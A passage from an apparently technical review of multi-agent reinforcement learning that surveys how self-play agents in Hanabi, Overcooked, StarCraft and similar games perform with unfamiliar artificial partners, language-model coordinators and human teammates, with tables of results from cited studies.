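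Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only the record of the game. So if the shuffle is fair and the player uses only the record, a lasting gap means that the partner's choices carried extra information, but it doesn't show how the player used that information. A player that always plays the card its partner last pointed at can have a large gap if the partner tends to point at playable cards. A gap near zero is also ambiguous, because an agent that only plays cards it knows to be safe has a gap of exactly zero with any partner.

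*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) uses the measure to compare people with a series of Hanabi agents. The agents were trained with off-belief learning, a form of Q-learning, not MAPPO. Level 1 agents learn to interpret past actions only by their literal content, and agents at each later level can also interpret them based on how the level below plays. The table shows the results for pairs of agents at the same level and for pairs of people.

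| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The higher levels play cards that look much riskier if hints are taken literally, but they make fewer mistakes than level 1. Most of level 5's gap between literal risk and actual failures comes from its habit of playing a card as soon as the partner names the card's colour, without knowing its rank. Taking hints literally, these plays would have a 41.1% chance of failing, but only 0.8% of them fail.

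People also use this habit well, with a gap of 40.9 points on these plays, compared with 40.3 for level 5. They also have conventions that the agents almost never use. In the best example, a player hints about one card to get their partner to play a different card, which no hint has touched. When people played such a card right after a colour hint about another card, the literal failure probability was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of the plays failed.

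These results describe experienced players, because the 9,017 human plays come from an online platform whose community publishes and teaches a system of conventions. A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level 5 averaged about 24 points per game, while the human players averaged 18.5.

### The same people with different partners

Fukushima and colleagues also examined recorded games in which people played with one of three rule-based agents. The Full and Intentional agents chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do next. The Outer agent gave informative hints without this reasoning. People chose cards with similar literal risks with all three agents, but the results differed greatly.

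| AI partner | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

Two participants supplied over half of the human plays, but the difference was not limited to them. Among people who had played with both Full and Outer, the gap was on average 16 points larger with Full. People seem to have taken similar risks whether or not their partner's hints justified them, as they would if their assumptions about their partner were fixed. But they may also have adapted in ways that don't show in the averages.

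People's results on cards that no hint had touched fit the same explanation. Human pairs failed on 22.3% of these plays, well below the literal prediction of 68.5%. People with AI partners failed on 84.3%, above their literal prediction of 72.2%, perhaps because they expected signals that the agents never sent. However, the two groups were different people, and failing more often than predicted does not prove that anyone misread a signal.

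### Blocking a convention

The convention gap shows where players do better than literal information would allow, but not how much the team depends on each habit. Fukushima and Puphal tested this dependence by blocking a certain kind of play whenever a level 5 agent was about to make it, so the agent took its next-best action instead. Blocking any common play is disruptive, so they also blocked plays at random, at the same rate, for comparison.

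Fukushima and Puphal first stopped both agents from responding immediately to colour hints. The average score fell by 2.03 points, but many of the blocked plays came one turn later. The agents still treated a colour hint as a sign that the card was playable. When the researchers prevented the agents from ever playing a card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

Next, the researchers divided the plays into finer categories and blocked the eight that contributed most to the gap. Blocking the largest of these by itself lowered the score by 0.39 points, but random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27, which leaves only 0.12 points that might be due to the loss of the convention. The drops from blocking each of the eight separately add up to 0.77 points, while blocking them all together lowered the score by 1.84.

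Fukushima and Puphal attribute this to the agents having several ways to convey the same information. If one is blocked, they use another, so the full loss appears only when many are blocked at once. General disruption may also explain part of the extra loss, since 1.84 and 0.77 are both raw losses and disruption could build up faster than the number of blocked plays. The agents had also never trained under these restrictions, and further training might have reduced the loss.

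If MAPPO policies have similar backups, testing one habit at a time would underestimate how much they rely on their partners. A researcher might block a MAPPO cook's response to plates, see little change in the score, and wrongly conclude that the cook did not depend on its partner's signals. The cook could be using its partner's position as a second signal with the same meaning. In Hanabi, the researcher could avoid this problem by keeping the policy unchanged, replacing its partner with an agent from another training run, and measuring the convention gap again. If the player took the same risks but failed more often, its plays would show which hints it was still responding to as if they came from its old partner.

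## How much is lost with unfamiliar artificial partners?

When researchers give a trained agent an unfamiliar partner, the team's score sometimes collapses and sometimes hardly changes. The same algorithm can produce both results, so no single figure describes how much self-play agents lose. The loss depends on the new partner and on what the task requires the partners to agree on.

### Early experiments

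Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, made one of the early measurements. They trained pairs of agents with Reactor, an algorithm that combines policy gradients with learned action values. The two agents in a pair learned independently, without a centralised critic. After repeating the training with different seeds, the researchers mixed the pairs and calculated the share of the score that the agents lost:

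$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

Here $\bar D$ is the average score of agents that trained together, and $\bar O$ is the average score of agents from different runs. In the invented kitchen results from the first section, the loss would be $(200-70)/200$, or 65%.

| Game and map | Same run | Different runs | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
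| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfind | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

The laser tag losses grew with the size of the map, as each player saw less of it. Laser tag is not a team game, since a player earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, and the table adds both players' points together. The losses show that the policies had fitted each other closely, which is not quite the same as a failure to cooperate. Agents lost almost nothing in Gathering, where players collect apples, or in Pathfind, where both earn a point once both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents didn't need to coordinate in these games.

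Hanabi is a fully cooperative game. Bard and colleagues used ACHA, an actor-critic method, and Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, to train agents to play it. When they mixed the agents in teams of two and four, scores fell sharply in any team with more than one kind of agent. Agents from separate ACHA runs had learned different conventions and played badly even with each other, whereas separate Rainbow runs seemed to arrive at similar strategies.

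*Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2020) confirmed that five Rainbow agents trained by self-play were compatible with each other. They averaged about 18.6 points in self-play and 18.8 with each other. Their averages fell to between 3.7 and 4.7 when they were paired with seven simple rule-based agents.

Two of those seven partners were very weak by design: one chose its moves at random and the other played very risky cards. The other five were reasonable players that averaged about 14.8 points when paired with each other, but only 5.9 with the Rainbow agents. Rainbow did best, at around 8 points, with the two that would play a card without being certain it was safe. Canaan and colleagues point out that this willingness may suit Rainbow's preference for hinting at playable cards. *Behavioral Differences is the Key of Ad-hoc Team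 Cooperation in Multiplayer Games* (2023) also reports that Rainbow agents failed with partners that used different strategies.

A gap of zero between self-play and cross-play scores does not guarantee that agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Hanabi allows many conventions, but these Rainbow runs had apparently learned compatible ones, which the rule-based agents did not share.

Matiisen and colleagues trained MADDPG agents to cover three landmarks, and their results show how an average can hide such failures. In the run where agent 3 nearly always chose landmark 3, the trained team covered all the landmarks in 48% of episodes. The researchers then tested each agent with two scripted teammates, leaving a different landmark free each time.

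| Trained agent | Landmark 1 free | Landmark 2 free | Landmark 3 free |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent 1 | 65% | 42% | 3% |
| Agent 2 | 28% | 75% | 2% |
| Agent 3 | 5% | 2% | 78% |

The nine cells average 33%, a moderate drop from 48%. But each agent did better with the scripted teammates than with its training partners when its favourite landmark was free, probably because the scripted agents went straight to their places. When only its least favourite landmark was free, it nearly always failed.

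Across five training runs, shuffling the order of the agents in each episode gave similar success rates with trained and scripted teammates. Training several alternative policies for each seat raised the score with trained teammates but did not close the gap between trained and scripted teammates. The policies differed from one another, but apparently not in ways that mattered for working with the scripted agents.

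### MAPPO teams in StarCraft

The most extensive results for MAPPO itself come from mixed-team tests by Wang and colleagues. The tests covered five tasks and used teams trained with MAPPO, IPPO and three forms of Q-learning (VDN, QMIX and IQL). The table compares the average return of each algorithm's own teams with the average when they are mixed with teams from the other four.

| Task | MAPPO, own team | MAPPO, mixed | Loss | IPPO, own team | IPPO, mixed | Loss |
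|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 marines against 6 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 48% | 16.7 | 10.4 | 38% |
| 8 marines against 9 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 26% | 19.1 | 16.0 | 16% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 19.9 | 17.1 | 14% | 19.0 | 17.6 | 7% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 16.9 | 11.6 | 32% | 11.8 | 10.8 | 8% |
| Predator–prey | 10.6 | 3.4 | 68% | 17.0 | 3.8 | 77% |

The first four tasks are SMAC battles with a maximum return of 20. In predator–prey, three agents chase a fourth and earn a point whenever at least two of them reach it at the same time.

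MAPPO lost a larger share of its score than IPPO in all four battles, partly because it started from a higher score, but a smaller share in predator–prey. In mixed teams, it also scored lower than IPPO in three of the four battles. With eight marines, the difference was 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The battle results are less favourable to MAPPO than the closer comparison with QMIX and IQL teammates in the ten-marine battle, but the two algorithms were tuned separately, so the results again don't support a firm conclusion about the critic.

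Larger teams in the marine battles were also less outnumbered, so they may have been better able to tolerate badly coordinated moves. A team of five has 83% as many units as the enemy, and a team of ten has 91%.

The table probably overstates the typical loss, because Wang and colleagues chose tasks in which separately trained teams clearly clashed. They dropped 6h_vs_8z, MPE's navigation task and two smaller or evenly matched marine battles because the effect was not significant. Matiisen's agents could not give up their favourite landmarks in the same navigation task, but they used a different algorithm and were partnered with a script that ignores everyone else. Teammates from another training run may leave the expected landmark free more often than such a script.

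*Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) also uses teams from these five algorithms, but to test agents designed to work with unfamiliar teammates.

### Unfamiliar situations in the original Overcooked

Gessler and colleagues asked why separately trained Overcooked agents fail when paired with each other. They trained ten agents with PPO on each of the five original layouts and tested every pairing for 500 episodes.

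The researchers also trained ten agents with modified starting states. Before training and at intervals during it, they had every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth state. Each agent then kept training with its usual self-play partner, but began each episode from a randomly chosen saved state. An agent could start in a kitchen as two other agents had left it, but it never trained with those agents. The total amount of training stayed the same.

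| Layout | Ordinary: same run | Ordinary: other runs | Varied starts: same run | Varied starts: other runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Ordinary self-play agents lost almost nothing on the first two layouts. On the other three, cross-play scores rose sharply when training began from more varied states. In Counter Circuit, some pairs of ordinary agents failed completely, but no pairs trained from varied states did.

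Wider state coverage helps when a new partner causes problems by creating unfamiliar situations. If a cook has only collected onions from the left-hand counter, starting some episodes with an onion on the right teaches it to continue from there. Each cook can learn to handle either counter, so they don't need to agree on one.

Gessler and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button can light either of two numbered bulbs. The lit bulb's number is always odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can tell which animal she saw no matter which button she presses. Ten pairs trained with independent Q-learning failed in cross-play because each Bob had learned only the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

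The paper reasonably concludes that state coverage explains most of the gap in Overcooked, but it overstates the result by saying that the gap nearly closes on every layout. On the three difficult layouts, the average gap fell from 94 points to 41. In Coordination Ring, 71 points remained, partly because self-play scores also improved. The new agents scored nearly as much with strangers as ordinary agents did with their training partners.

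The test was also favourable, because the saved states came from games between the same ten agents that the researchers later paired. Each agent had therefore practised in situations that its future partners had created. A stronger test would use a separate group of agents to create the starting states.

A negligible gap can make agents look more robust than they are. The gap in Cramped Room was only 2 points, but Carroll's older self-play agents may freeze in that layout, or repeatedly pick up and put down the same onion, when a human partner leaves plates on several counters.

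### Conventions in OvercookedV2

The original game seldom requires a convention, so Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2, the source of the simplified two-cook kitchen in the earlier sections. In OvercookedV2, as in that kitchen, some cooks depend on information that only their partners can see. Starting positions can also vary.

The new layouts come in three types, each with a simple and a harder version. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who sees the sign can press a button that reveals the recipe to the other cook, but pressing it loses points. Self-play partners can avoid this penalty by inventing a different signal.

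Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button. The cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, so they can try a code with a new partner and change it if the soup is wrong. In Demo Cook, they don't get this feedback, and one cook has to show the recipe through its own cooking, for example by putting the first ingredient in the pot.

The researchers compared four training methods, with ten runs of each: ordinary self-play, self-play with varied starting states, Other-Play and Fictitious Co-Play. Other-Play randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the task during training, in this case the recipe ingredients. Fictitious Co-Play trains one agent to work with a fixed collection of self-play agents, including earlier versions of them. The underlying algorithm was PPO, and the policies had a recurrent layer. Each table cell gives the score within a run, followed by the score between runs.

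| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
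| Demo Cook, simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | ≈180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

Scores can be negative because the game can deduct points for delivering the wrong soup. Ordinary self-play agents scored below zero with unfamiliar partners on four of the six layouts, worse than the zero that two inactive cooks would have scored. In the replays, mixed pairs repeatedly stood still or delivered the wrong recipe.

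Varied starting states helped much less here than in the original game. On the ring version of Grounded Coordination, they made almost no difference to the cross-play score. An agent can practise with an onion on every counter and still not know whether a new partner uses it to mean onion soup or tomato soup. The exception was the simple version of Demo Cook, where they raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112. In that layout, the message is the ingredient in the pot, and any cook who understands the recipe would interpret it in much the same way. Much of the original loss there may therefore have come from unfamiliar situations.

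Other-Play raised the cross-play score on every layout, but it stayed below zero on three. Fictitious Co-Play was the only method with a positive cross-play average on every layout, but its agents averaged only about 58 points when paired with themselves, compared with about 168 for ordinary self-play. Gessler and colleagues suggest that a larger collection of training partners might help. They also note that a Fictitious Co-Play agent never trains with a copy of itself, so its score when paired with itself is already a test with an unfamiliar partner.

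None of the four methods did well in the test-time layouts, where the best cross-play score was 23. To succeed there, agents must tell partners apart and switch codes after a failed delivery, and they did not learn to do this reliably with any of the methods.

The averages also combine pairings with very different scores. In the simple version of Grounded Coordination, ordinary self-play had a cross-play standard deviation of 124 points, possibly because some pairs shared a code by chance while others used opposite ones.

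### Why a new teammate sometimes makes little difference

The December 2025 HeMAC study, *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, found no loss. A HeMAC team has two drones that chase moving targets and two observers that help the drones see them. Each IPPO agent had its own network. The researchers tested the trained team, then tested it again after replacing one randomly chosen policy per episode with an agent trained with DDQN, a form of Q-learning.

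The IPPO team averaged 125 points with its usual members and 129 with the replacement. A team that had trained with a rotating set of PPO, Q-learning and actor-critic teammates scored 153 and 175. PPO agents that shared one network among the drones and another among the observers scored close to zero in both tests, which shows only that they had not learned the task.

The study argues that IPPO prevents private conventions because the partners keep changing as they learn. This can't be a sufficient explanation, because partners also change throughout ordinary self-play in OvercookedV2, and those agents learn conventions that fail with strangers.

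The division of roles is a more plausible explanation. An observer that finds a target helps any nearby drone, and the drone doesn't have to decode a message to know what to do. But fixed roles are not enough on their own, because ordinary self-play agents lost 61 points with partners from other runs in Overcooked's Forced Coordination layout, where a counter separates the cooks and one has to pass supplies to the other. Roles probably help when an agent can do its job without knowing exactly how its partner does theirs.

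HeMAC may also have few equally good conventions. Gessler and colleagues explain the negligible losses in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages the same way, since most successful strategies there look alike. The Rainbow agents complicate this explanation because their separate runs were compatible even though Hanabi has many possible conventions. Cross-play performance depends on how many conventions training actually reaches.

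A third possibility is that the DDQN agent was an easy partner. It replaced only one of four policies, so every remaining agent still had two familiar teammates. The study does not report how well the DDQN agent played with a team of its own. If it was more skilled than the agent it replaced, that could have made up for some loss of coordination.

The scores also varied too much to rule out a substantial loss. Their standard deviations were 142 points with the usual team and 154 with the replacement. If each average had come from 100 independent episodes, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of about 41 points, or a third of the IPPO team's score. Variation between training runs would widen that margin.

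HeMAC is still useful evidence that self-play does not always produce agents whose performance collapses with unfamiliar partners. Pathfind, two of the five original Overcooked layouts and the SMAC tasks that Wang and colleagues dropped are also evidence of this. A more informative HeMAC test would replace several teammates at once with agents from many separate runs, after measuring how well each one performs with its own team.

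### What makes losses comparable

The percentage loss depends partly on the baseline score. For the Rainbow agents, an obvious baseline is their self-play average of 18.6. They averaged 4.2 with all seven rule-based partners, a loss of 77%. Without the two hopeless partners, the average rises to 5.9 and the loss falls to 68%.

Even that comparison overstates the loss from unfamiliarity, because the five remaining partners were weaker players than Rainbow. Canaan and colleagues also trained a Rainbow agent with all seven rule-based agents, and it averaged about 14.5 points with those five. The self-play agents scored 59% lower than that. This is still a large loss, but it is a better estimate of the effect of unfamiliarity because it compares two agents with the same partners.

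The retrained agent also shows that Rainbow's network could play with the rule-based agents. But the retrained agent had only adapted to a different set of partners, and it averaged just 5.6 points when it played with itself.

Partner skill matters just as much in predator–prey. MAPPO scored 10.6 with its own team and 0.3 in mixed teams with IQL agents. But IQL teams scored only 2.0 by themselves, and even an agent trained specifically to work with unfamiliar teammates scored only 4.8 with IQL agents, so MAPPO could not have avoided most of its 10.3-point drop. The loss with QMIX agents is harder to attribute to weak partners, because QMIX teams scored 23.3 by themselves, while mixed MAPPO and QMIX teams scored 2.7.

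Scoring rules can also exaggerate or conceal failures. Canaan and colleagues gave a Hanabi team zero points if it lost all its lives, even if it had played many cards correctly. SMAC rewards damage and kills even in battles the team loses, so a return of 10 out of 20 doesn't mean the team won half its battles. Where scores can fall below zero, as in OvercookedV2, a percentage loss can exceed 100% and means little. A difference in points is easier to interpret, but only within the same task.

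The number of training runs matters too, because pairings that share a run are not independent. Wang and colleagues treated each mixed evaluation as an independent trial, so their confidence intervals may be too narrow.

### Language models as unfamiliar partners

Language-model agents can fail with unfamiliar partners even when they have had no joint training. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, written descriptions of small cooperative games. Each model wrote programs that controlled both players, with instructions to make the policies work with independently written programs. The researchers then paired one player from each program with the other player from a different program.

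| Game | Same program | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Brittle Bridge | −185 | −86 | −147 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric version | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |

Cat and Dog is the light-signalling game from an earlier section, except that showing Bob the animal now deducts 5 points and guarantees a final score of 5. Most programs instead used the light, which has no penalty, but they gave it different meanings. Some matched "cat" with "on" because they treated each as the first of its pair. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, and matched "cat" with "off".

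In Narrow Tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends of a passage and have to change places. Only one can fit through the middle at a time, so the other must wait, and every step costs a point. Claude Opus 4.5's programs always scored −5 when one program controlled both agents. When two separately written Claude programs each controlled one agent, the average was −68. This is what would happen if one program always sent the left-hand agent first and the other always sent the right-hand agent first. Only three pairs were tested, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

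Brittle Bridge also requires a leader and a follower, because the bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long, which carries a 1,000-point penalty. However, some models wrote programs that failed even when paired with themselves; DeepSeek V3.2's averaged −598. The low scores between different models therefore reflect both incompatible roles and poorly written programs.

The symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi shows that language models can also agree without practising together. The game has two equally good codes, and nearly all the programs chose the same one by matching the letters A and C with the numbers 1 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents find it hard to use the meaning of labels. But labels are a fragile basis for agreement, because two models that both rely on alphabetical order could still choose opposite codes if one used English and the other used German, where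 *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a short set of written principles telling them to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments. In Cat and Dog, the average score between different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, close to the guaranteed 5, while the score within one program fell from 9.75 to 5.50. The same advice lowered scores in a ten-round version of the game, in which players could agree on a code as they played. When Grok 4.1 Fast chose each move directly and played with a copy of itself, its average fell from 95.8 to 50.0 because it now took the safe option in every round.

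More capable models do not always cooperate better. With a high reasoning budget, Claude Opus 5 chose to show the animal 74% of the time in Cat and Dog, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so 11% of the time, much less often than GPT-5.2. Hayler and colleagues also cite a Hanabi benchmark in which stronger models did score higher when different language models played together. The best averaged around 15 points, but programs helped them by working out what the hints implied, and losing every life did not reduce their score to zero.

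Reasoning from a written description has one advantage over joint training. In another small game, Bob controls a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice can see which. If Alice jumps only when it is a trampoline, Bob can safely pull the lever. According to earlier research cited by Hayler and colleagues, agents trained with MAPPO and QMIX usually settle on a solution where Alice never jumps and Bob never pulls the lever, because neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Several language models found the better solution by considering both players' choices together.

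These experiments can't show what joint training would do to language models. A literature search found no study that used multi-agent PPO to train language models together and then paired them with new partners. Such training could strengthen the associations that models already share or replace them with a code that only the training partners understand.

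## How do self-play agents work with people?

Self-play agents usually score worse with people than with their training partners. People differ from one another, react more slowly than trained agents and make mistakes. They also bring habits from other games and partners. But people learn as they play and can make up for some of an agent's rigidity, so a human-agent team's score depends partly on how well the person has adapted to the agent.

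### Overcooked with copies of people

In the founding study, Carroll and colleagues (2019) used PPO to train self-play agents for each of the five Overcooked layouts. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, so the results should apply closely to MAPPO. They also used population-based training, in which three PPO agents train together and altered copies of the best replace the worst.

To create a stand-in for people, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing and trained networks to predict each person's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. They split the recordings in half and trained a clone on each half. They used one clone as a training partner for another PPO agent and kept the other, the proxy, for testing. On most layouts, the agent began with self-play and gradually moved to playing with the clone, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let it do all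 the work.

The self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower with the human proxy than with themselves, and they struggled to match the score of a behavior-cloned agent paired with the same proxy. The agent trained with a behavior-cloned partner did much better with the proxy.

Part of the self-play agents' loss arose because the proxy was a weaker cook. To measure this part, the researchers trained a PPO agent with the proxy itself. If $\sigma$ is the self-play policy, $h$ the proxy and $\beta$ the policy trained with the proxy, the loss is

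$$J(\sigma,\sigma)-J(\sigma,h)=\big[J(\sigma,\sigma)-J(\beta,h)\big]+\big[J(\beta,h)-J(\sigma,h)\big].$$

The left-hand bracket is the loss that remains after practice with the proxy, and the right-hand bracket is the loss that practice would remove. For example, if self-play scores 200, the agent that practised with the proxy scores 150, and the self-play agent scores 90 with the proxy, the total loss of 110 divides into 50 and 60. Carroll and colleagues found both kinds of loss.

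Planning also failed on the two layouts where it was fast enough to test. One planner computed the best plan for both cooks, took the first step, and replanned after its partner moved. Its score fell sharply with the proxy, largely because its plans relied on the partner moving optimally and the proxy was much slower. Another planner, which used a model of its partner, did well when that model was the proxy's own policy, but often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game when the model was the other clone.

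### What changed with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It beat both in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the two in the others.

The table shows how many games between people the researchers kept for cloning on each layout, and the approximate score below which they discarded a game. These games lasted about 1,200 steps, three times as long as the test games.

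| Layout | Games kept | Minimum score | Agent trained with a clone, playing with people |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cramped Room | 16 | 220 | Beat both self-play methods and pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17 | 280 | Did the same from one seat, but left most of the hard work to its partner from the other |
| Coordination Ring | 16 | 150 | Beat both self-play methods and pairs of people |
| Forced Coordination | 12 | 160 | Did less well, with a poor clone |
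| Counter Circuit | 15 | 180 | Did less well, with a poor clone |

The advantage over self-play was smaller with people than with the proxy, and it depended on which games were included. Some participants mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would make it fail. The researchers excluded 41 games in all. With the uncooperative games included, the difference from self-play was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

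The self-play agents' mistakes suggest that they rely on fixed assumptions about their partners. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In Coordination Ring, they usually acted as if everyone would move in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Cramped Room, they always carried soup along the same route, but people learned to keep out of the way. The proxy couldn't learn this, which may be why self-play looked worse in simulation.

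Carroll and colleagues also tested how well each agent's policy predicted people's actions. The self-play policies predicted them poorly, often giving almost no probability to the action a person took. A self-play agent trains with a copy of itself, so this test roughly measures how much its implicit partner model differs from real people.

Training with a clone may also have helped because clones act more randomly than self-play agents and so lead their partners into more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because the planners could handle any situation and still did badly. Gessler and colleagues later found that varied starting states remove much of the cross-play loss in Overcooked, which makes the explanation more plausible.

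### Hanabi players and their partners

In Hanabi, an agent can score well with agents from other training runs and still score badly with people. Hu and colleagues asked people to play one game with each of two agents. One was trained by ordinary self-play with a version of the Q-learning method SAD. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) reports in a survey of results that this agent averaged 23.99 points with itself and 20.99 with agents from other seeds, but only 9.2 with people. The other agent was trained with Other-Play and averaged 15.75 with people. The experiment used only two shuffles of the deck, so these averages may not hold for other shuffles.

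Siu and colleagues compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. Each of 29 participants played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but individual results varied widely, so this is weak evidence that the agents were equally good. Of the five participants whose total scores differed most between the agents, four scored higher with Other-Play.

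Participants nevertheless preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. One participant scored 70 of a possible 75 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced were much harsher on Other-Play than the 10 novices.

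These results are for Other-Play, which is designed to prevent some of the arbitrary conventions that ordinary self-play produces, so they do not measure ordinary self-play. Some Other-Play agents still use a colour hint to tell their partner to discard the fifth card, an arbitrary convention that a person could learn only by watching many games.

### Why score and preference can differ

A Hanabi score is shared by the whole team, and it also depends on the shuffle and on how well the person compensates for the agent. Participants' opinions of how the team had played rose slightly with the score, but their opinions of the agent did not. Some found Other-Play easy to play with only because they had given up on working with it. After the agent ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

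*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested the relationship between team score and teamwork rating on a larger scale. Each of 241 people played with two of eight Hanabi agents. Participants earned a dollar for every point of their average score, so they had a reason to value a partner that scored well. Yet after the researchers excluded an agent that moved at random, the correlation was only 0.20, which means score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

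Participants could also press a button when a move by their partner seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent was already enough to show that the card would fail. Training rewards only the final score, and losing one of the first two lives takes away no points. An agent could therefore learn to waste a life when it has lives to spare, which a person would probably see as a blunder.

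Obvious blunders can't explain all the ratings. In games between agents, Other-Play made them 1.2% of the time, and a highly rated off-belief agent made them 1.0% of the time. The blunder rate did not significantly predict ratings once the random agent was excluded.

The larger study also weakens the 2021 result. Its participants gave SmartBot and Other-Play similar teamwork ratings, so the earlier preference for SmartBot may have depended on a small group with many experienced players. People can evidently like a learned partner, since they gave off-belief agents some of the highest ratings.

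Recent studies with people often leave out ordinary self-play. Neither the 2025 study nor the Hanabi experiment in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) included it. The Hanabi experiment's 94 participants played with another person, a rule-based agent and a Rainbow agent that had trained with the rule-based agent rather than with itself.

### A benchmark with imitation people

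Experiments with people are slow and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer proxies for human Hanabi players instead. They first trained recurrent networks to imitate the players in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online platform. But when three copies of one of these networks played together, they lost all their lives, and so scored zero, in about 71% of games.

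The researchers then improved the clones through self-play with IPPO, with a penalty for moving away from human play. With a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, training minimises

$$L(\theta)=(1-w)\,L_{\text{IPPO}}(\theta)+w\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}}(\cdot\mid\tau)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\tau)\big).$$

$L_{\text{IPPO}}$ is the usual IPPO loss, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new policy's action probabilities are from the clone's after the history $\tau$. If the clone chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0 for a policy with the same probabilities, 0.37 for one that picks each action equally often and 1.76 for one that swaps the probabilities. The share of zero scores in three-player games fell to about 0.3%. Without the penalty, training from a clone produced policies that were weak, incompatible with people or both.

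The challenge gives other researchers only 3,079 of the recorded games and lets them test an agent once, in 1,000 games against proxies that stay on the organisers' server. This prevents them from fitting an agent to the test partners and favours methods that need little human data. The table gives average scores out of 25.

| Agent | Two players | Three players |
|---|---:|---:|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
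| Trained with a clone as partner | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved with IPPO | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Ordinary self-play with IPPO | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the players' conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| Clone alone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Proxies with each other | 22.76 | 20.86 |

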